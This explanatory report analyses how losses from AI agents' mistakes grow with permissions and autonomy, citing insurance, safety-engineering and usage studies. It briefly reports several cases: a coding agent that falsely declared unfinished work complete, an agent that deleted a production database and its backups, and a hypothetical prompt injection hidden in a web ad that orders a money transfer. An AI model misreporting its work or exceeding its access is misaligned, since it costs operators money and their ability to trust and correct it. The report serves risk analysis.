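# How the damage from a single AI mistake grows as agents gain permissions and autonomy

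## What does "risk is rate times exposure times severity" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, making payments or sending messages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure such systems, describes how agents take a high-level instruction in ordinary language, form a plan, and then place orders, move funds or modify software with little or no human oversight. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members, contrasts agents with the models that banks have long used. A wrong estimate from a credit model usually leads to a loss only after a delay and human review, whereas an agent's wrong action takes effect directly.

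People disagree about whether the danger from such mistakes is growing. Those who think it is shrinking point out that newer models misbehave less often per use than older ones. Trout and colleagues report one such analysis, by an insurance company that specializes in AI. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of AI usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this because the data are noisy and cover only a few years, and the incident index mixes many kinds of harm, including deliberate misuse.

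The other side can accept the 80% and still worry, because total harm depends on three things: how often a system misbehaves, how much people use it, and how much harm each misbehavior does. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses per incident are rising as AI takes on more consequential work. They cite cases ranging from a refund policy invented by an airline's chatbot to lawsuits over deaths. Most of those cases involve systems that only produce text, so they are weak evidence about agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, puts the point more directly in the design rule "autonomy raises failure severity". An agent that can only advise wastes people's time when it is wrong, but one that can change the network may make an unsafe change and then fail to reverse it. The survey labels the rule as qualitative and offers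 no measurement.

### The three factors and their units

A misbehavior, in what follows, is an action that the user or operator did not want and would object to, whether it comes from error or from misaligned aims (aims that differ from the ones people meant the system to have). The misbehavior rate is the number of misbehaviors per action. Exposure is the number of actions in a period, and severity is the harm that one misbehavior does, in money, lives or another stated unit. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

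expected loss = misbehavior rate × exposure × severity

Multiplying misbehaviors per action (rate) by actions per year (exposure) and dollars per misbehavior (severity) gives risk in dollars per year. Without severity, the result is only the number of misbehaviors per year. An incident is a misbehavior that someone noticed and recorded, so a count of incidents tracks rate times exposure, minus whatever went unnoticed, and doesn't measure cost.

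In the insurers' index, incidents doubled each year for two years, so they quadrupled while usage grew about twentyfold. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%. If these figures are roughly right, total losses still rose unless the average loss per incident fell by at least three-quarters.

Economists who study accidents have long distinguished rate from exposure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) uses the example of driving, where the activity level is how many miles someone drives and the care level is how cautiously they drive each mile. A driver can become more careful and still have more accidents by driving a lot more.

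The rate also needs a stated denominator, because an agent can have a lower rate of harm per step than another agent but a higher rate per session. Nagaraj and Lee compute the chance of at least one harmful action in a session as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance that any single step does harm and *T* is the number of steps. Suppose an older agent does harm once in 1,000 steps and takes 10 steps before a person checks its work. Its chance of a harmful action before the check is about 1%. A newer agent does harm half as often per step but takes 100 steps before a check, so its chance is about 4.9%.

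An agent's autonomy is how long or how far it acts before a person checks it. Its permissions are the actions its operator technically enables and allows, such as spending, deleting or deploying. Together, autonomy and permissions make up the agent's authority. Permissions mostly affect severity because they limit the harm a mistake can do, for example by preventing the agent from deleting a database.

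Some versions of the formula give authority its own factor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by exposure, "action authority" and propagation, which is the number of further steps a failure passes through before anyone catches it. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and a "blast radius". These versions mostly divide severity differently, but their terms can be confusing. In the data-governance book, "exposure" means the value at stake in the affected system, while here it means a number of actions. The book also points out that an organization can substantially cut expected harm without changing the failure rate, by narrowing what its agents may do. Widening what they may do raises expected harm in the same way.

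### Two years of one million actions

An average rate and an average severity can describe a situation that applies to nobody. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger from nuclear power plants, illustrates this with deaths from falls. The average American's chance of a fatal fall was about one in 10,000 per year. But people 65 and over accounted for almost three-quarters of those deaths, so the average was too high for the young and too low for the old.

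Agents have a similar spread of uses. The same model may tidy a calendar for one customer and deploy code to a payment system for another. The safer procedure is to work out the loss for each kind of use and then add up:

expected loss = Σ (exposure × rate × severity), summed over the kinds of use

In an invented example, a company's agents perform a million actions a year. A misbehavior costs $10 in most of these actions, which are low-stakes, and $100,000 in the few that are high-stakes. In the second year, the company installs a model that misbehaves half as often and, perhaps because it is pleased with the model, doubles the number of high-stakes actions. In this example, someone notices every misbehavior, so each one counts as an incident.

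| | Actions | Misbehavior rate | Expected incidents | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, low-stakes | 990,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 990 | $10 | $9,900 |
| Year one, high-stakes | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Year one, total** | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | | **$1,009,900** |
| Year two, low-stakes | 980,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 490 | $10 | $4,900 |
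| Year two, high-stakes | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Year two, total** | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | | **$1,004,900** |

Incidents halve from year one to year two, but the expected loss falls by only half of one percent. Total exposure is the same in both years, so growth in usage can't explain this. A larger share of the actions in year two are high-stakes, which raises the average cost of an incident from about $1,010 to about $2,010. If 40,000 of the million actions in year two had been high-stakes instead of 20,000, the expected loss would have doubled to about $2 million, still with only 500 incidents.

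The example depends on the gap between $10 and $100,000. If a high-stakes misbehavior cost $1,000 instead, the better model would reduce the loss from $19,900 to $14,900, a drop of a quarter, which is about half the reduction you would expect from its lower rate. If a company kept its mix of uses unchanged, its losses would halve along with the rate. The arithmetic shows that losses can behave as they do in the example, but whether real losses do depends on how much of the total comes from high-stakes uses and how fast those uses grow.

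Multiplying averages would also have given the right answer in this example, because in each year high-stakes and low-stakes actions go wrong at the same rate. In year two, the cost of a misbehavior, averaged over all actions, is $2,009.80. Multiplying that by one million actions and a rate of 1 in 2,000 gives $1,004,900, as in the table. If the new model had improved only on low-stakes work, high-stakes actions would still go wrong once in 1,000, causing 20 incidents, and low-stakes actions would cause 480. The total would still be 500 incidents, and the overall rate 1 in 2,000, but the expected loss would be $2,004,800, and the product of averages would capture only about half of it. If high-stakes actions instead went wrong once in 10,000 and the total stayed at 500, the 2 high-stakes and 498 low-stakes incidents would cost about $205,000, and the product of averages would be nearly five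 times too high.

The general statement is that

expected loss = exposure × (average rate × average severity + covariance of rate and severity)

where both averages, and the covariance, run over all actions. The covariance is positive when the expensive actions are also the ones that go wrong more often, negative when they go wrong less often, and zero when there is no linear relation between the two. Only in the zero case can the simple product stand. (Total incidents times the average cost *per recorded incident* always gives the right total, but this is bookkeeping after the fact. Nobody knows that average cost before the incidents have happened.)

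The factors could be linked in either direction. Nagaraj and Lee expect them to rise together, which bankers call wrong-way risk. In their account, the main source of extreme losses is an adversary who plants instructions in material the agent reads, and an agent with valuable access is presumably the one most worth attacking. They also warn that permissions that normally go unused may come into use under stress. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, so their concern is reasoned but not based on measurement. The factors could also move in opposite directions, because people tend to keep their most reliable tools, and their own attention, for work where an error would do serious damage.

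Published misbehavior rates do not establish how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, partly because many come from tests designed to provoke failures. The AI company Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from one such test of its own, because it was looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A rate from such a test applies to the test's scenarios, so it cannot simply be multiplied by the number of actions in ordinary use.

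### Where the formula comes from

Multiplying risk factors this way developed in safety engineering, where people could often estimate one factor but not another. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low" but admitted that nobody knew its exact value or ever would.

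Fine (1971) presented an early three-factor version in *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards* to help safety officers at the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory decide which hazards to fix first. His risk score is consequences × exposure × probability, where exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises and probability is the chance that it then leads to an accident. Kinney and Graham (1980) describe a similar product of factors that Kinney and Wiruth published in 1976.

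Fine used rating points instead of measured units. Fifty compressed-air hoses in a machine shop, likely to injure somebody's eye, scored 300. A propane tank that might explode, kill a man and destroy $200,000 of property scored 37.5. That may well be a sensible order for spending a safety budget, but the points understate differences in damage. Damage of up to $1,000 rates 5 points on Fine's scale and damage of over $1 million rates 100, so a difference of at least a thousandfold in dollars becomes twentyfold in points. A company that scored its agents' mistakes from 1 to 100 would understate its worst cases in the same way.

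The *Reactor Safety Study* defined risk as frequency (events per unit of time) times magnitude (consequences per event). It gave the example of car accidents, where 15 million accidents a year, with one death in every 300, result in about 50,000 deaths a year. Splitting frequency into a rate and an exposure gives the three factors used here. *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk* recounts that engineers in the chemical industry already used such a rate, comparing occupations by the number of deaths in a fixed number of hours worked. Insurers are now adapting the formula to AI. Trout and colleagues begin their pricing formula with severity × probability × usage. They would estimate severity from past incidents and deliberate attempts to break the system, probability from tests under realistic conditions, and usage from direct measurements, such as the number of calls to a model,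 instead of the usual proxies of company size and revenue.

### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

The *Reactor Safety Study* acknowledged a weakness in its own definition of risk. An accident that happens every year and kills one person causes the same average number of deaths per year as one that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. The study treated this mainly as a fact about public attitudes, namely that society tolerates a single large disaster less well than many small accidents.

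In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that defining risk as "probability times consequence" is misleading because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely large one, when these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed that a risk analysis should answer what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did happen. They listed each possible scenario in a table with its likelihood and consequence, and defined risk as the whole table.

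The product of rate, exposure and severity doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose one agent misbehaves 100,000 times a year at $10 a time, and another misbehaves once a year on average at $1 million a time. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. If misbehaviors are independent, the first agent's annual loss will almost never differ from $1 million by more than about 1%. The second agent costs nothing in about 37% of years and $2 million or more in about 26% of them. A firm with $1.5 million in reserve can budget for the first agent, but the second would exhaust the reserve about one year in four. Banks, as Nagaraj and Lee explain, build the expected loss into their prices and hold capital to cover the gap between that average and a very bad outcome. An insurer likewise needs a larger buffer when losses vary more around the same mean.

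Kaplan and Garrick turned their table into a curve by ordering the scenarios by damage and adding up the likelihoods, starting from the worst. For every size of loss, the curve gives the chance of a loss at least that large. In the two-year example, the company expects 1,000 misbehaviors that cost $10 or more in year one and 500 in year two. It expects 10 that cost $100,000 or more in each year. The curve therefore drops for small losses but not for large ones, which is more useful to know than that the count halved or that the total stayed the same. This distinction matters most if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total.

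Despite the objection, the formula still works as a way to compute an average. Kaplan and Garrick allowed that an analyst can reduce the curve to a single number, though with "a great loss of information", and the average may be enough for a large organization with many small, independent losses. The broader definition is still in use, however. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* presents the scenario table as the more general definition and the expected value as one measure derived from it, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

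Nobody can list every scenario, as critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* complained, and this problem is worse for agents than it was for reactors. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line to the table for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its likelihood with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that no such event has happened in all the operating experience so far, and its strength depends on how much experience there is. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could point to some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melted core. An agent that received permission to deploy code last month has only one month of experience, which rules out very little even if nothing went wrong.

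## How do permissions raise the damage one action can do?

A new permission can make a model's errors more damaging even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a model reads an invoice for $1,150 as $11,500. If the model can only write text, a clerk may notice the mistake before paying. If the clerk catches 95% of such errors, a misreading costs on average 5% of the $10,350 overpayment, or about $518. If the model can send the payment itself and nobody checks it first, the misreading costs the full $10,350, at least until the supplier returns the money. If the model can also edit the supplier's record, it may schedule the wrong amount as a monthly payment. And if it directs another agent that orders stock, that agent may cancel a delivery because the budget seems to be spent.

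*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) make the same point about agents in general, but neither survey measures how much the harm grows. Xu and colleagues give the example of a biased model that starts making discriminatory decisions.

An agent's permissions also tend to stay fixed while its reliability varies. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* that a system typically checks an agent's permissions once, when the agent signs in, although the agent's behavior depends on whatever it has read since. An agent that handles clean invoices well has the same access to the bank account when it reads a garbled invoice.

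### Five parts of severity

The severity of a misbehavior depends on how much the agent can reach, how fast it acts, how long people take to notice, how much of the damage they can reverse, and how far the damage spreads to other systems.

Engineers often call an agent's reach its "blast radius". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines this as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorization. It depends on the agent's credentials, network connections and tools, and on any service that will act on the agent's behalf. Telling the agent not to delete files doesn't reduce its blast radius. Shi and colleagues instead use the term to describe whether an action stays inside an isolated area or affects critical parts of the whole system, which is closer to spread. They score it separately from the confidentiality of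 the data and how hard the action is to undo.

An agent's reach can grow faster than its number of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that an agent with permission to read confidential files and send email can leak the files, although neither permission alone would allow it. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Most pairs are presumably harmless, but someone has to identify the harmful ones.

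The faster an agent acts, the more it can do before anyone reacts. According to Shi and colleagues, in December 2025 a phone agent trying to buy tickets tapped the screen so fast that services such as WeChat and Alipay flagged its users as bots and froze their accounts. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and the users had asked it to buy the tickets.

The time until someone notices a mistake matters because an agent's own report may be wrong. Jarmak describes a coding agent that resumed an earlier attempt, found a nearly finished task list, ticked off the remaining items and declared the work complete, although neither attempt had changed anything. Jarmak also cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which about 91% of the visible corrections required the user to step in explicitly. Tang and colleagues could not count mistakes that no user noticed.

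An action can have an undo button and still not be fully reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsiders who have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post fails the last requirement if people have read it. Often the best available remedy is compensation, such as a refund or, in an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026), a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification.

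Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools by how reversible their actions are. Agents can call these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 62% in the lowest class, which covers read-only calls, and 21.5%, more than half of the rest, in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and the percentages count available tools, not how often agents use them. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Another 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and six put it in a more reversible one.

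The two researchers also found in experiments that restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents but erased work that a colleague had done since. A mistake that is easy to undo within a minute may therefore be hard to undo the next day. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, about 90% of the episodes they classed as misaligned took up effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible harm. This is reassuring about coding with a user present, but it is weaker evidence about payments or public messages.

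Spread is damage in systems that the agent never touched. A wrong stock figure, for instance, may lead a separate ordering program to buy too much. For harm measured in money, the five parts fit together roughly as follows:

loss ≈ (1 − share recovered) × the smaller of (amount within reach) and (speed × time until someone stops it) + damage in other systems

Speed here is in dollars per hour. The formula treats the share recovered as fixed, although in practice it usually falls as time passes.

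### A purchasing agent with a $5,000 account

Suppose a purchasing agent misreads a reordering rule and starts making one wrong $50 payment a minute from an account that holds $5,000. Nobody refunds the payments, and the error affects no other system. The whole run counts here as one misbehavior because a single error causes it. Counting each payment as a separate $50 misbehavior would give the same total.

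If a person checks the account every hour and stops the agent, at most 60 wrong payments go out, for a loss of $3,000. A daily check would leave time for 1,440 payments worth $72,000, but the account's $5,000 balance runs out after 100 minutes, which limits the loss to $5,000. The $3,000 and $5,000 maximums are loss caps, the most that one misbehavior can cost given the limits on the agent. If the error is equally likely to begin at any moment between checks, the average loss is lower, at $1,500 with the hourly check and about $4,830 with the daily one.

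The balance reflects the agent's permissions and the interval between checks reflects its autonomy. A larger account shows how they interact:

| Account balance | Loss cap with an hourly check | Loss cap with a daily check |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| $500,000 | $3,000 | $72,000 |

The loss cap is $3,000 when the account is small and someone checks every hour. Putting a hundred times more money in the account doesn't change the cap if checks stay hourly. Moving to daily checks raises it to only $5,000 if the account stays small. Making both changes raises it to $72,000. A company that judged each change separately against its current setup would find both nearly harmless.

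Checks after the fact limit damage only when it builds up over time. If the agent is allowed to send the whole $5,000 in one payment, even a check every minute leaves all of it at risk. Only a limit on payment size, or approval beforehand, would reduce that loss.

Scales of autonomy often blur this distinction. Su and colleagues' five levels rise with an agent's memory, planning and use of tools, so a company can't tell from a level how much the agent can spend or how often anyone checks on it. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of recorded agent failures, actual harm occurred in 8% of the cases involving assistants, 8% of those involving agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This pattern would fit autonomy turning errors into harm, but differences in how the cases came to light could also produce it. The approval group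 has only two records from real-world use or safety failures, while the fully autonomous group has 33. The percentages also don't measure how large each harm was.

### Money

Without permission to pay, a purchasing agent can at worst recommend a bad purchase that a person then makes. The purchase could still be very expensive, but someone has to decide to make it. Permission to pay removes that decision and lets the agent repeat an error at machine speed.

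The account balance, a maximum payment size, a budget for the period, and the chance of a refund usually limit the loss from a mistaken payment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) includes a budget cap in a nested series of limits, along with isolating the agent's program and files, restricting its network access, and limiting how many requests it can make.

Each of these financial limits can fail in an ordinary way. If the $5,000 account refills itself from a $500,000 reserve, its balance no longer limits the loss, and the most that can be lost between daily checks is $72,000 again. A maximum payment of $100 doesn't block any wrong $50 payment. An agent that can order on credit or accept a contract can commit money that was never in the account. A supplier that has already shipped the goods may refuse a refund.

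A permission check also doesn't establish whether a payment makes sense. Shi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a web advertisement contains text, too small for a person to see, that orders a money transfer. The agent has permission to read the screen and open the banking app, so the transfer goes through if the user has authorized automatic payments.

### Code deployment

An agent that can only propose code does harm when a developer accepts and releases it. An agent that can deploy code can put an error directly into software that people are already using. If the error overcharges customers by $1 an order and the shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, the agent's single action causes $10,000 of harm an hour, because the software repeats the error on every order.

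Companies normally limit the damage from faulty code with automated tests, a second reviewer, release to a few users at a time, and the ability to restore the previous version. Restoring it stops new damage, but can't unsend an email, refund an overcharge or recover a record that the faulty code has overwritten.

Review and testing work best together when they miss different flaws. Suppose a reviewer and a tester each miss one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, one flaw in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same flaws, one in ten does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this reasoning to software that AI writes, reviews and tests, because a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to introduce.

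Experiments support part of this argument. In the 1980s Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by different people often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, whose work the paper cites, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five coding agents wrote using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found substantial common failures. Their experiment tested only how agents write code for one programming problem, so it doesn't show how often an AI reviewer would miss an AI author's mistakes in a real company.

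### Infrastructure

Infrastructure is the servers, databases, networks and access controls that other programs run on. Access to it mainly increases the reach and spread of a mistake. Without access, an agent can damage the application it works on or give an engineer a bad command, but with access it can delete a database that twenty applications depend on or cut the connection between them.

Backups are the main limit on the loss, but they work only if the agent can't access them too. Jarmak cites a report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The agent's credentials also allowed it to delete the backups, though the company's engineers may well have thought of the backups as separate. Nine seconds is shorter than any realistic interval between human checks, so the agent's autonomy hardly mattered once the deletion began.

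Separate credentials may also fail, because an agent can have indirect routes to the same power. It might find a stored administrator password, change the access rules, or use a helper service with wider access to do the deleting. Narrow permissions are difficult to set on some platforms because harmless and destructive requests go through the same interface. Even with read-only access, an agent can disclose a customer database.

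The account of the deleted database is self-reported. It shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. Jarmak found no controlled comparison of practices for containing agents.

### Directing other agents

An agent working alone can do only what its permissions allow, but when it can direct other agents, one wrong instruction may lead to many wrong actions at once. In Jarmak's system, a controller once gave several coding agents the wrong starting version of a project, and work had already begun by the time an automatic check blocked one of the changes.

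A subordinate agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, but this limit fails when the agent inherits more access than its task needs. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. They report that company agents usually run with the access of the employee who created them. One interviewee from a healthcare organization explained that a colleague with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with someone without that access, who could then see the records through the agent. The interviews are good evidence that organizations face this problem and worry about it, but they don't show how often it causes harm. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company.

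Muruaga proves that under certain rules the blast radius cannot grow as one agent delegates to the next. Every resource gets a weight for the damage it could cause, and every agent gets a damage budget. An agent's blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to use and whose weight is no more than its remaining budget. If each agent passes on only permissions it has and a budget no larger than its own, and the budget it has already used counts against the next agent, then the next agent's set must lie within its own. Recording who delegated to whom is not enough alone to keep the blast radius from growing.

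The proof compares each agent with the one above it in a single chain. Agents that work side by side also need a shared limit. If a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit creates ten helpers and gives each a $5,000 limit, no helper can spend more than its creator could, but together they can spend $50,000.

An agent can also extend its reach by influencing other agents, even when no permissions are transferred. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's direct radius, based on its own actions, from its effective radius, which includes what it can bring about through others. In the paper's worked example, which uses an invented system and doesn't measure radius in money, counting one agent's influence on others roughly quadruples its radius, from about 0.055 to 0.219. An audit that listed only the agent's own permissions would miss this increase.

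Errors can pass along a chain of agents even when every later agent does its job correctly. Suppose one agent records the wrong bank details for a supplier, a second pays the invoice to those details, and a third confirms that the payment matches the record. The match doesn't show that the details are right, because the payment was based on the record. Trout and colleagues describe a similar problem in an experiment where two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. The agents then took their agreement as confirmation instead of verifying it independently. The same procedure would have confirmed a shared error just as readily.

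### Many agents on one model

Correlated failure happens when many agents share a model, a tool or an input, and the same fault affects them all, even if they don't communicate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes one form, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same model fail on the same inputs and so cannot serve as backups for each other.

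Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $3,000 loss on any given day. The average loss is $3,000 a day whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If all the agents always fail together, the company loses $300,000 on one day in 100, a hundred times the loss from a single failure, and nothing on the other days. Simultaneous failures could also raise the average loss if they overwhelmed the people who would normally notice and repair them.

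Nagaraj and Lee come close to this extreme by assuming that agents on a shared base model have a failure correlation near one. In their model, a bank therefore has to add up the agents' worst losses and gets no credit for spreading its risk over many agents. The true correlation for agents in ordinary use is unknown and presumably differs by type of fault. A defective model update might affect almost every agent, while a misread invoice might affect only the agent that received it.

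Using different models helps less if the models resemble each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that as models become more capable, their errors become more correlated. If so, improvements that make each agent fail less often may also make the remaining failures more likely to coincide.

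The market for models is concentrated as well. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) serve over 80% of deployments. They cite *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that the three companies had 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. That estimate comes from a survey of about 500 US decision-makers and is weighted to approximate spending, so it doesn't count agents. Tully and colleagues work for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which Dataconomy notes is a major investor in Anthropic.

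Even in a concentrated market, a company may use models from several providers. In a16z's *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 81% of the companies surveyed were using or testing at least three model families. The venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. But if a company uses one model for code, another for customer service and a third for documents, a fault in the coding model still affects all its coding agents.

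Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a fault at one provider might do limited damage. Each provider offers several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps most in an outage, which everyone notices. It helps much less if the model keeps running but makes a subtle error, because nobody knows to switch.

A change in a model's behavior, like a hurricane, can cause many insurance claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a hurricane is an external event whose losses grow with its measurable strength, whereas a change in a model's behavior may have no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Changes that affect many users at once have already happened. In 2025, OpenAI made a widely used chatbot more flattering and reversed the update a week later. Trout and colleagues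 wrote in July 2026 that vulnerabilities that could affect agents across all providers had appeared only in demonstrations, and they knew of none that had caused a major loss.

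## How much authority do AI agents have, and why does it grow?

Two studies from early 2026 measured parts of the authority people give their agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted the tools developers publish for agents and tracked how often people download them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers what agents did with the tools they had.

### Tools that change something

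Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a tool registry for Model Context Protocol servers, which are small programs that each give an agent one or more tools. After removing duplicates and false matches, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human experts also labeled samples of the tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

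Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, which are the hardest to limit. An owner can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but an agent that can open a supplier's catalog in a browser can also open a bank's website.

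An action tool isn't necessarily dangerous, so Stein also estimated the stakes. The model matched each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then matched the task to an occupation. An O\*NET survey asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein treated occupations that score below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes, and those above 75 as high-stakes.

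Most action tools supported medium-stakes jobs, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than its high stakes would predict. The scores rate occupations, so they can overstate the stakes of a tool that does only an easy part of the job. Medical tools, for instance, tend to process images and don't authorize prescriptions. The scores can also understate the stakes, since a browser tool presumably counts as computing work even when an agent uses it to log in to a bank.

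The number of servers that can handle payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein is particularly concerned about tools for cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight. But the total number of public tools grew by a similar factor, 36-fold, from about 4,888 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it doesn't suggest that payments are becoming a larger share of what agents can do. There is much stronger evidence that agents are shifting from reading to acting than that the stakes of their actions are rising.

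Even the 65% figure is uncertain, because downloads are only a proxy for use. A download shows that someone installed a server, perhaps automatically on a new virtual machine, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. Download counts also miss tools that run remotely and the ready-made connections inside chatbots. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight tools that write and two that read, its downloads count as 80% action even if everyone installs it to read. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few of them could change the result. Stein concludes that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

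### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic observed agents at work, but only those built on its own models. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude then read each call in context and judged how risky it was, how independently the agent was acting, and what safeguards were in place.

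It judged only 0.8% of the calls irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The irreversible share is far lower than in Waghmare and Sufi's catalog of tools. The two definitions differ, but it is plausible that agents have many tools with lasting effects and mostly use others.

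These figures are reassuring about the typical action but less informative about expected loss, because 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls, and those could account for most of the damage. The 73% is also an upper bound, because a manual check by Anthropic's researchers found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Its findings of no involvement were nearly always correct.

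The risk scores are harder to interpret. Claude gave deploying fixes to live web applications an average risk of 3.6 out of 10, and autonomous cryptocurrency trading only 2.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it regards the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements. It also left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, which protects privacy but could hide an unusual agent with access to something very valuable. The researchers also couldn't link calls into sessions, so if an agent read a confidential file and then emailed it, those steps would appear as two separate actions.

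People oversaw agents less on harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. If complex tasks also tend to involve more valuable systems, which Anthropic did not measure, agents get less supervision on tasks where they could do more damage.

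Anthropic has a fuller view of Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions. By default, users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That may work just as well for unreleased code, but it works much less well for an action that does all its damage at once.

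The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users were more careful or had smaller tasks.

A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Because it covers only coding, it can't be used to update the figures for irreversible actions and safeguards across other kinds of agents.

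### Agents with access to personal accounts

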